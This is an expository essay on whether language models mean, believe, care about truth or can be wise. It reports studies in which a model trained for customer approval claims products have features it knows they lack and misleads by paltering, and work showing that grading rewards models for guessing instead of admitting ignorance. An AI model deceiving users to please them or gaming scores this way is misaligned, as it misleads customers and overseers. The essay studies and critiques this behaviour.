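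Lederman and Mahowald think names that a model invents are much harder to explain. Suppose you ask a model to draw a creature out of keyboard characters, and it calls the tail a "florp". When you ask for a longer florp, it draws a longer tail. No author ever used "florp" for this tail, so the word can't have inherited its reference from the training text. If the model has beliefs and intentions, a simple explanation is that it meant the word to refer to the tail. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well, so invented names would be evidence that models have them.

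A defender of bibliotechnism could say that "florp" refers to the tail only once you start using it for the tail. That reply works for a conversation with a person, but two copies of a model could agree on a name and use it to divide up a task without anyone reading their messages. Lederman and Mahowald think bibliotechnism could account for new names only by becoming so complicated that there would be little reason to prefer it. This is a good argument for anyone who accepts interpretationism. Someone who doesn't can treat talk of a model's intentions as a convenient way to predict what it will do, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

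### What text leaves out

Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings for words. People might rate how pleasant "holiday" is, how strongly they experience "thunder" by hearing, or how much "kick" involves the foot. Researchers can ask a model for the same ratings and see how closely its ratings match people's.

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), Xu and colleagues compared language models with people on several aspects of word meaning. The models came close to people on emotion, on how much a word stands out, and even on how easily it calls up a mental picture. They did worse on the senses and, it seems, worst where the body is most involved.

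 *The Grounding Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison with the same pattern.

A model trained only on text presumably has no mental pictures, but it can match people's ratings of them by learning from text which words call them up. The ratings therefore test knowledge *about* human experience, and a poor match on touch or movement may only mean that people seldom write about such things. But Abdou and colleagues (2021) recovered part of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from conversation, and we don't usually say that their word "red" is meaningless.

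Models trained on images as well as text came closer to the human ratings, but it's unclear exactly how much the images contributed, because such models often differ from text-only ones in other ways. Xu and colleagues suspect that the benefit doesn't grow steadily with each added sense, and that partial access to the senses might be enough for humanlike concepts.

When people list what comes to mind for abstract nouns, they mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations, even though nobody can see or touch something like justice. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments of this kind with 21 language models and found that their answers differed greatly and consistently from people's. This is a problem for Piantadosi and Hill, who use "justice" as an example of a word that has meaning without a clear referent. If the human concept of justice depends partly on how injustice feels,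 a model may have learned a different conceptual role for the word. However, the models' answers might also differ because they have learned to answer such questions like a dictionary. Researchers found internal features related to sensation and social life in Google's Gemma models, so models may contain this information even when their answers don't show it.

### Disagreements about models and about meaning

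More research on models could settle some of these disputes but not others.

| What gives words meaning | What a model would need | What research on models could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speakers' intentions | Intentions of its own | Whether intentions explain its behaviour better than anything simpler |
| Relations between concepts | Internal states related roughly as ours are | How close the match is, and for which words |
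| Causal history | Words that lead back to things through earlier speakers | Very little, since everyone agrees that people wrote the text |
| Function | Training that selected states for tracking the world | What the training rewarded, and which states it kept |

Schüle's dispute with Coelho Mollo and Millière is partly about models. Researchers could compare a model's internal states before and after training on human ratings, and check whether those states follow what is true or what people usually write. The gap in sensory ratings also concerns models, and it could shrink as developers add sound, touch and movement.

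*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) and Mandelkern and Linzen agree on the main facts about models, including that the training text already carries the results of human contact with the world. *A Categorical Analysis* argues that models exploit this contact without having any of their own, and so avoid the grounding problem instead of solving it. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply that we also rely on other people's contact with the world whenever we talk about Peano. To decide between them, we need to know how much contact with the world people need in order to refer to things, and we can't learn that from experiments on models.

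Chen and colleagues distinguish a system's internal properties from its history. Suppose an exact copy of a language model came about by chance, with the same weights but no training. If meaning depends on relations between concepts, the copy's words mean the same as the original's. But if meaning depends on causal history or on what training selected, the copy's words mean nothing, even though both models would answer every question the same way.

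## What would it take for a machine to be committed to the truth?

Even if a language model's words refer to things, so that its statements can be true or false, the model may have no stake in whether they are true. The philosopher John Haugeland thought the trouble with AI was that computers don't give a damn. On this view, intelligence includes caring whether one is right, and a machine could answer every question correctly without caring.

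### Reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed this idea in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the abstract of a talk on the same subject, he distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. *Reckoning* is the calculation that computers excel at. *Judgment* is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responds to the situation at hand. Smith expects AI to produce world-changing reckoning systems, but thinks nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgment.

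A simple satnav is a reckoning system. Suppose it directs a driver over a bridge that a flood has washed away. The driver stops, because a map is supposed to match the road and is wrong when it doesn't. The satnav repeats the instruction. Its symbols stand for roads and bridges only because people interpret them that way.

Smith sets several conditions for judgment. A system has to tell appearance from reality, such as the bridge on a map from the bridge over the river. It also has to *defer* to the world. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) explains this as knowing that the world takes precedence when a representation fails to match it. The system must also care about the difference between appearance and reality. Smith writes that "that difference must matter, to it" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*). The system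 also has to take itself to be a knower, presumably because only something that sees itself as having a view can see that the view might be wrong.

He also thought that dividing the world into objects, which he called *registering*, takes intelligence. Early AI programs started with a list of well-defined objects and reasoned about them logically. Neural networks start with much messier input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and have to find the objects in it. Smith considered this an improvement, because the world doesn't come neatly divided. The number of islands in a group, for example, depends on how small a rock you are willing to count as an island. Mitchell points out that language models have much less of this work to do, since they learn from text by people who have already divided the world into named things.

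### The swapped USB stick

In Smith's best-known example, someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick.

A person who looked away at the wrong moment would also miss the swap, but would have one particular stick in mind and could understand that a different one might now be in the slot. The computer has only the description "the stick in slot A", which fits whichever stick is there. Smith concludes that the computer can't distinguish the stick from the description.

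A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but that only makes the description longer, and the trickster could copy the number too. Smith argues that the two cases need not differ in anything the computer can detect at the moment of copying. Representations are useful because they let us keep track of things we aren't in contact with. Keer places this in the "middle distance", where a thought is neither tied to what is directly in front of the thinker nor cut off from it.

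A language model seems better able than Smith's computer to handle the difference between a stick and a description, at least in words. If you tell it that someone swapped the sticks, it can presumably work out that the file is on the wrong one and that you may want the file back. But its answer doesn't show that the difference matters to it. Mitchell thinks chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but don't have any, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

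### Is the standard too high?

Smith calls judgment the standard to which human thinking should aspire, which implies that people often fall short of it. Attorneys, for example, are capable of judgment but don't always use it. In a comment under Mitchell's essay, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI and litigation complains that attorneys don't check their case references and rely on ones that a model has invented.

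This weakens the case that people draw from Smith for keeping a person in charge of decisions that require judgment. Smith was terrified that we would rely on reckoning systems for such decisions. But to know whether keeping a person in charge helps, we need to find out how often people use their judgment and what happens when they don't. A machine that makes fewer harmful mistakes than tired or careless people may be the better choice for some tasks, even if it lacks judgment.

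It is also hard to say which tasks require judgment. Deciding whether to grant a loan may look like pure calculation until an applicant explains that she missed two payments because she was in hospital. Opinions about where the boundary lies also change. People once admired mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, but came to regard it as mindless after machines took over the work. Smith compares judgment to practical wisdom, an ideal that goes back to Aristotle, so he didn't invent the standard to rule out whatever machines can't do yet, as these changes might lead one to suspect.

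Other philosophers would choose a different ideal. Thomas Hobbes defined reason as nothing but reckoning. A utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best consequences, might say that good judgment is mostly predicting and comparing consequences accurately.

Smith's conditions are also hard to test. Keer found it difficult to tell when Smith was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving a gap for a future theory. David Chapman, who hadn't read Smith's book, guessed in a comment on Keer's review that its key observation is that nobody has a clear idea of what it would be to actually care about the world.

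Deference is the easiest condition to test, because we can give a system evidence against one of its claims and see whether it revises the claim. We also have to give it bad evidence, since a chatbot that drops a true claim whenever the user objects is deferring to the user rather than to the world. To test for caring, we could look for the behaviour by which we recognise it in people, such as checking one's work when nobody is watching or admitting a mistake even when it is to one's disadvantage. People's concern for the truth is shaped partly by praise and punishment in childhood, and we don't usually conclude that it isn't real, which weakens the sceptic's objection that a machine does these things only because training rewarded them.

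### Do language models bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for what people say without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. A job applicant might say that he has always admired the company's products without asking himself whether he has, because he only wants to make a good impression. In a passage that the blog Language Log quotes, Frankfurt explains that bullshit need not be false, but that the bullshitter always tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", or what he is up to.

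In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that language models can't be concerned with truth, and that developers design them to produce text that looks as if it is meant to be true. They therefore call everything a model writes bullshit, including the true statements. They reject the usual description of a model's false statements as hallucinations, and they don't think the models are lying either. Hicks and colleagues think the choice of word matters because descriptions of a new technology influence how the public and policymakers understand it.

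"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. The hard kind involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, while the soft kind involves only indifference to the truth. The paper claims that language models clearly produce at least one of them.

One reply is that this argument overlooks later training, in which developers also reward models for correct answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such training can give some internal states the function of tracking the world. Hicks and his co-authors could respond that a system can track the truth well without being concerned about it. But if a lack of concern is enough for soft bullshit, then a thermometer is a bullshitter too, which seems absurd. The difference may be that a chatbot, unlike a thermometer, writes as if it had looked into the matter.

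Researchers also disagree about whose attitude to the truth counts. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu also accuse language models of bullshitting, but they base the charge on the designers' intentions because they think AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the system itself as the agent. It calls the outcomes the system pursues its "effective intent" and the system's internal representation of reality its "effective belief". We can then ask whether what a model says depends on what it "believes", even if we can't find out whether it cares about the truth.

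### An index of indifference

Liang and colleagues measure indifference with a *Bullshit Index*. They give a model multiple-choice questions about statements and take the probability it assigns to "true" as its belief, p. They then record whether the model claims the statement is true (y = 1) or false (y = 0) when it talks to a user. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y, calculated as

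r = (average p when y = 1 − average p when y = 0) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of statements that the model claims are true. The table applies this to three imaginary speakers who hold the same beliefs about four statements.

| Statement | Belief | Honest speaker says | Liar says | Bullshitter says |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | True | False | True |
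| B | 0.8 | True | False | False |
| C | 0.2 | False | True | False |
| D | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| Correlation r | | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The liar gets the same low score as the honest speaker, as Frankfurt's account requires, because both pay attention to the truth. But the index is undefined for a speaker who calls *every* statement true, even though such a speaker would be a good example of indifference. The formula uses the average belief for statements the speaker calls false, and in this case there are none.

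### Telling customers what they want to hear

Liang's group used the index to study training on human ratings, which developers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their main experiment, an AI assistant works in a simulated shop where customers can see only the prices. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, such as 8K resolution on a television, that it lacked the feature, or they told it nothing about the feature. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

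| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training worked in that more than 80% of the answers now got the top rating, but the Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29 on its scale from 0 to 1. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. In Smith's terms, the model still had the information that the product lacked the feature, but this no longer determined what it said.

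The assistant also used *paltering*, which means saying something true in order to mislead. For example, a salesperson might praise a fund's past returns and leave out its high risks. A test that checks each sentence for truth would not detect it. Paltering increased by 57.8% after training and became more harmful than claims without evidence. It lowered the value that customers got from their purchases by an estimated 0.89 points, compared with 0.49 before training.

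Asking models to reason step by step before answering didn't reliably help. With that instruction, GPT-4o-mini produced 20.9% more empty rhetoric and 11.5% more paltering.

These results may not generalise far. The researchers tested the effect of training on only two small models, Llama-3-8b and Llama-2-7b, and they trained them for immediate customer satisfaction in a shop where customers couldn't check the models' claims. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of bullshit they measured increased by only about 8 to 10%. An AI system did most of the classification. It agreed with the majority of human judges in 70 to 90% of cases, but the judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as bullshit.

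Training on human ratings can also make models more truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which it reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This is compatible with the shop experiment, because raters can often recognise a well-known conspiracy theory as false, while the customers couldn't see the television. Training for approval seems to promote truth only as far as the people giving approval can recognise it and want to hear it.

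### Does a model believe anything?

The Bullshit Index relies on the assumption that models have something like beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models represent the world but leave open whether they have beliefs. A belief has to represent the world and, together with desires, guide action. If you want milk and believe that the shop is open, you will tend to go there. Many philosophers think that having beliefs partly consists in having such tendencies, which would mean that a system without desires has no beliefs.

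AI agents that write software are good candidates for having beliefs. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes there is a bug in a certain file and wants to fix it. But the user supplies its goal, and it usually starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Its behaviour may also come from a mix of influences, including its training and the user's instructions, rather than from one coherent set of desires.

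Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can change how a model behaves, and it is hard to attribute a belief to someone if it depends on how you phrase the question. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to achieve it. If the second reply is right, the changing answers would be evidence that the model lies rather than that it has no beliefs. The shop experiment fits this reply fairly well. The first reply allows for beliefs but leaves little room for commitment, because the agent that made a mistake no longer exists when the next conversation begins.

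The philosopher Grace Helton's work suggests another objection. She argues that you have a belief only if you ought to give it up when there is strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A model's weights don't change after training, so it may seem that the model can't change its beliefs and therefore has none. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation, for instance from a correction or a few examples. A model's activations during a conversation could then be beliefs because they respond to evidence, while the fixed representations in its weights may not be.

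Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue, in Millière and Buckner's summary, that we are right to say a model answers our questions, and that answering presupposes beliefs and intentions. But we also say that a calculator answers questions, so our ordinary use of the word isn't enough to show that the model believes anything.

### Looking for truth inside the network

If models have beliefs, we should be able to find internal states that distinguish what a model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Several groups have trained probes on models' activations to separate true statements from false ones, and some claim to have found such states.

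Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it tracks the truth. A system that was wrong about almost everything would hardly have beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic, so a model that takes a statement to be true also takes its negation to be false.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works for different subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
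- *Use*: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

Popular probes had trouble meeting the coherence condition in tests. According to Millière and Buckner, probes that could recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Suppose a probe responds to words that often occur together. It will classify both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Such a probe detects something that usually accompanies truth in its training examples, rather than truth itself.

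These failures mean that we can't yet check a model's sincerity by looking inside it, though models may still have beliefs that a better probe would find. A reliable truth probe could reveal cases like the one in the shop, where a model says one thing and represents another.

Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that we can measure how confident a model is. If we ask the model how confident it is, its answer depends partly on chance. If we instead ask it a question many times and count the answers, the result depends on settings that control how random the output is. We can also look at the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, but these are probabilities of pieces of text, not of facts. For example, a model may give a high probability to "A" in a multiple-choice test partly because it tends to choose the first option. This problem also affects the Bullshit Index, which measures belief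 by the probability of the first token. But a bias that was the same before and after training wouldn't easily explain such a large change in the index.

### Why models invent answers

Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. The group thinks such errors have ordinary statistical causes and can arise even when the training text contains no mistakes.

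The argument compares producing statements with sorting them. Given a pile of statements, half true and half false, we can use any language model to sort it by calling a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Roughly speaking, the model produces errors at least twice as often as it missorts statements. When there is no pattern to learn, as with birthdays, the sorting can't be much better than chance, so a model trained to match the distribution of its training text will nearly always get those statements wrong.

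How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training text. Alan Turing found a way to estimate what a sample has missed. If 20 of your first 100 butterflies belong to species you have caught only once, there is a chance of about 20% that your next butterfly will belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, we can expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With at least 99% probability, the exact bound for birthdays is

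error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of these single mentions, N is the number of training examples, and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. For s = 0.20 and 100 million examples, the result is about 0.18 − δ.

The last term, δ, measures poor *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she predicts a 70% chance of rain. Training on text tends to make δ small, because a miscalibrated model could usually improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. A base model that makes few such errors must therefore be badly calibrated or have seen most of the facts more than once.

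The proof applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator would never invent anything if it answered "I don't know" to every question it couldn't handle. Not all errors are about missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it receives the word as the tokens "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

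Truth plays a limited part in this mathematics. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a statement counts as a fact if it could appear in the documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The newer proof avoids this problem by assuming that everything in the training text is correct. Neither result distinguishes a model that tracks what is true in the world from one that tracks an accurate text.

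### When a guess pays

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of the 100 questions on a test, and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, which on average gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, for a score of 70. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the second model.

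Kalai's group proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's confidence is c, the expected value of an answer is

c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive when c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t, so answering raises the expected score only if the model's confidence is above the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess at 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, compared with +0.6 under ordinary grading.

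| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Value of a guess at 60% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

In the 100-question test, with a threshold of 0.75, the cautious model still scores 60, but the guesser drops to 70 − 30 × 3 = −20.

The rule has to be part of the instructions, because a sensible threshold depends on the situation. A wrong guess may do far more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. A model that adjusted its answers correctly to every threshold would show what Kalai and colleagues call *behavioural calibration*. Researchers can test for this by comparing correct and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to put a number on its confidence or looking inside it. Giving a model access to a search engine doesn't remove the need for such a rule, because ordinary grading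 still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

Kalai's group compares models to students who bluff in exams, and adds that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school. Someone who makes up a friend's birthday, for example, will soon be embarrassed. This is close to Smith's idea that something has to be at stake. But a test penalty is an artificial stake, and a model could learn to avoid it without caring about anything.

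### Is reliability enough?

Suppose a model passes every test described so far. It answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, and its confidence is justified. Its statements match its internal states, which meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions. It corrects itself when the evidence changes, and it doesn't mislead customers, even to please them.

This description would not satisfy Smith, because he requires that the difference between right and wrong matter to the system itself, and nothing in the description shows that it does. The model might report facts reliably, as a thermometer reports temperature, without caring whether its reports are correct.

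He has a good reason to ask for more. People who care whether a bridge is safe will check assumptions that nobody told them to check. A system that is truthful only because training rewarded it may stop being truthful when telling the truth no longer earns the reward, as happened in the shop. Even if a model is reliable on familiar tests, we don't know what it will do when a falsehood would serve its goal better.

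But that is a reason to test models in such situations, not to require that they care about the truth as well. Even people who care about the truth deceive themselves when a lot is at stake. If a machine remained truthful when falsehoods were rewarded, and looked for errors that nobody had anticipated, it would do everything that makes caring about the truth valuable in a source of information, and it would be hard to say what it failed to know or understand.

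A judge who sends someone to prison has to answer for the decision, and we expect her to be troubled if it was a mistake. If nothing matters to a machine, it can't answer for a decision in this way, however accurate it is. A court could reasonably rely on such a machine to establish the facts, but a person would still have to answer for the sentence.

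## What is wisdom, and can a machine have it?

A judge can know the law, get every fact right and still pass a foolish sentence. She lacks what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Smith compared judgment to this ideal. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) quotes Aristotle's definition of it as a capacity to act, guided by true reasoning, in matters that are good or bad for human beings.

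A practically wise person deliberates well about the good life as a whole, not just one part of it, such as health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) explains that Aristotle contrasted practical wisdom with the theoretical wisdom of Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew difficult and admirable things but not what was to their own advantage. A practically wise person also knows what to do when virtues conflict, for example when speaking up would be courageous but listening would be humble.

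Aristotle defined cleverness as the ability to find the means to whatever goal one has. A man who wants his mother's house, and finds the right words to talk her into a care home as she becomes forgetful, is clever. He may be wise if he wants what is best for her and can see what that is. Aristotle held that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

Aristotle thought that young people can excel at mathematics but not at practical wisdom, which deals with particular cases and so takes experience. The psychologist Sam Johnson similarly compares AI to a child genius in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) infers from Aristotle that programmers can't write practical wisdom into a machine, and that the machine would have to learn it. Language models do learn, but mostly from people's accounts of their own experience.

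### Grimm's three kinds of knowledge

Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, argues that wisdom is knowledge of how to live well, and that it requires knowing three things:

1. what is good or important for well-being
2. where one stands in relation to those goods
3. a strategy for obtaining them

A husband may rightly believe that a loving marriage matters to his well-being, but wrongly believe he has one because he hasn't noticed his selfishness damaging it for years. Grimm thinks he looks like a fool. Someone who sees such a problem but has no idea how to deal with it isn't wise either, since we expect wise people to give good advice. But wise people need not have achieved everything they value. Socrates knew he lacked knowledge of justice and looked for it by questioning everyone he could find.

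A language model probably comes closest to having the third kind of knowledge, because its training text contains advice from Stoics, Buddhists and newspaper columnists. The first kind is harder, because it includes knowing how much different goods matter compared with one another, especially in a particular situation. Grimm thinks experience can teach this. For example, a parent may expect a long drive with three children to be bearable and learn from the trip that it isn't. But he also says that old people, whether or not they are wise, can help others by telling them what such experiences are like. If so, a model trained on thousands of accounts of family car trips might be better at judging how bearable the next one will be than a parent who has never taken one.

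Some philosophers object that being told how to live well isn't enough for wisdom, just as a child who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire may still not understand why the fire happened. This is a fair objection to a model that only repeats that friendship matters more than money, but it has less force against one that weighs the two sensibly in a case unlike any in its training data.

The second kind of knowledge is the most difficult for a model. It has no marriage of its own to judge. It can try to judge the user's situation, but it depends on what the user says, and the foolish husband would describe a happy marriage. A friend at dinner might notice his wife's expression. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse counts this kind of perceptiveness, such as seeing that a smiling person is hurt, as a mark of practical wisdom. A model could ask the husband good questions, but it would still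 depend on his answers.

A model can at least know its own limits. In Evidence-Based Wisdom's interview *New York City and The Love of Wisdom with Stephen Grimm*, Grimm says that people who may not know a lot have a kind of wisdom if they are aware of their limitations and don't try to go beyond them.

Grimm's claim that wisdom requires *knowledge* is controversial. The philosopher Sharon Ryan thinks well-justified beliefs are enough, so someone trapped in a computer simulation without realising it could still be wise. Grimm replies that Confucius in such a simulation would believe he had friends when he had only strings of code, and so would be badly wrong about where he stood. *Grimm Wisdom* adds that figures such as Jesus, the Buddha and Confucius held conflicting views, so the knowledge requirement seems to imply that only some of them were wise. Testing a machine for wisdom would raise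 the same problem, because we would have to agree on what matters before we could confirm that the machine knows it. We could limit the test to points that most traditions share, but people most need advice on other points.

Grimm also observes that we speak of wise gardeners and wise stock analysts, but that it sounds odd to call someone wise about mathematics. He thinks this is because we need wisdom where facts are uncertain and no formula settles the question. If he is right, we can learn a good deal about the intelligence of AI systems from their mathematical successes in 2026, but very little about their wisdom.

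### When there is nothing to optimise

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) also connects wisdom with *intractable* problems, which don't yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation. It defines wisdom as a set of strategies for handling these problems. Johnson and Karimi's co-authors include the psychologist Igor Grossmann and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell.

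The standard way to optimise a decision is to calculate the expected value of each possible action *a*:

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o), summed over all possible outcomes o

Here p(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if you take action a, and v(o) is how good that outcome would be. You then choose the action with the highest total. In a 2025 preprint, Johnson and colleagues listed seven kinds of intractable problem, each of which undermines some part of this calculation.

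| Kind of problem | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incommensurable | The values have no common scale | Weighing a mother's safety against her independence |
| Transformative | The choice changes what you value | Deciding whether to have a child |
| Radically uncertain | Nobody can list the outcomes or assign them probabilities that aren't arbitrary | Judging the effects of a new technology over fifty years |
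| Chaotic | Tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes | Planning around the weather two months ahead |
| Non-stationary | The probabilities keep changing | Choosing a career while the job market shifts |
| Out-of-distribution | You have no similar cases to learn from | Treating a patient with unfamiliar symptoms |
| Computationally explosive | The calculation would take too long | Finding the perfect move in chess |

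People deal with such problems using what Johnson and colleagues call *object-level strategies*. Some are rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships". Others are stories about how events might unfold, as when a political consultant imagines that his candidate has lost and works out why. Formal procedures, such as a medical risk score, also count.

These strategies often conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound proverbs, but a person can't tell from either one when to follow it. A wise person therefore also needs *metacognition*, the ability to monitor and control their own thinking. They use it to find the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that disagree, and check that the result makes sense. For example, a mother might usually tell her quarrelling children to compromise, but she should question that advice if one child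 is taking advantage of the other.

### The cardiologist who asks a junior colleague

In the group's main example, Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, consults a junior colleague who knows more than she does about a patient's history. She has at least two reasonable rules of thumb, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts", and they point in opposite directions. She may also have a risk score from an algorithm. Johnson and colleagues break down what she does into four steps:

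1. She recognises that she doesn't understand the patient's symptoms (*intellectual humility*).
2. She asks her colleague for his view (*perspective seeking*).
3. She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant (*context adaptability*).
4. She adopts his view (*epistemic deference*).

She would have no reason to call without the first step, and without the third she would only be exchanging one rule of thumb for another. Deferring to the colleague would be foolish if he remembered a different patient with a similar name, or if his knowledge of the history had no bearing on the new symptoms. The same decision can be wise or unwise depending on how she reached it, so a test that records only the decision would not show which it was.

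Grimm could explain the case too, because Daphne knows where she stands on something that matters, which is how well she knows this patient. Self-knowledge is central to both accounts, but Grimm asks what a wise person knows about living well, while Johnson's group mainly asks how a wise person manages their thinking.

### Do models know their limits?

Johnson and colleagues credit language models with rudimentary metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, judge whether a step went in the right direction. But they have difficulty assessing their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence, and they often make up an answer when they don't know one. Most of the studies they cite date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Calibration tests check whether a model can tell if its answer is correct,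 which is easier than telling whether it has considered everyone affected by a decision.

*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compares models with human experts on a questionnaire about intellectual humility. The models averaged 41.4 and the experts 29.0, and the models' scores varied much less (a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 8.1). But the models' greater humility didn't make their case assessments more coherent, and humility was unrelated to decisions in either group.

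This is weak evidence of wisdom, because the questionnaire measures what people or models say about themselves. Daphne shows humility by asking her colleague, not by calling herself humble. A model can easily learn modest language from text and human ratings without learning when to stop and ask. The experts' results suggest the questionnaire may not be a good guide to human decisions either.

Other experiments test how models handle differing views. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), people and agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B made choices involving risk, first alone and then in pairs. The researchers measured how far each partner moved towards the other. The table gives the averages implied by their statistical model.

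| Pairs | Movement by the cautious partner | Movement by the bold partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Llama agents | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The bold partner gave way more in the human pairs, which became more cautious on average, while the cautious partner gave way more in the agent pairs, which became bolder. Giving way to a bolder partner isn't always unwise, because some risks are worth taking. But the result is a reason to worry about a proposal in *Imagining and building wise machines* to have several AI agents agree before taking an important decision. If cautious agents tend to give way, seeking agreement may remove the doubts it was supposed to bring out. The experiment involved only one model, and others may behave differently.

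Models can also write compromises for other people. In *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, 2,400 contrasting views about shared places and compared four ways of prompting it. The best method used a separate measure of how empathetic each draft was to both sides and gave the result to the model so it could revise, which worked better than asking it to reason step by step. This result fits the idea that models benefit from an explicit check on their output, although here the check came from outside the model. The researchers then trained two smaller models on the resulting compromises so that these models could work without the check.

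Asking people to rate a model's moral advice would be simpler, but their ratings would mainly show how they react to it. Someone who wants to hear that his mother will be happier in a care home may give high marks to a model that says so. Liang's shop experiment showed that training for customer satisfaction can make a model more misleading, and training on ratings of advice could do the same.

### Testing and training for wisdom

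Johnson and colleagues suggest adapting a method psychologists use with people. The model would read a story about a social dilemma or a choice between goods that have no common scale, then reflect on what to do next. Human raters would score the reflections using criteria fixed in advance, or other models could do so if their ratings agree with one another. The stories should be new, since published ones are probably in the training data, and detailed enough for the context to matter. Some should concern decisions that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Johnson and colleagues also think that no test can replace real-world experience, and that developers should therefore introduce such systems slowly.

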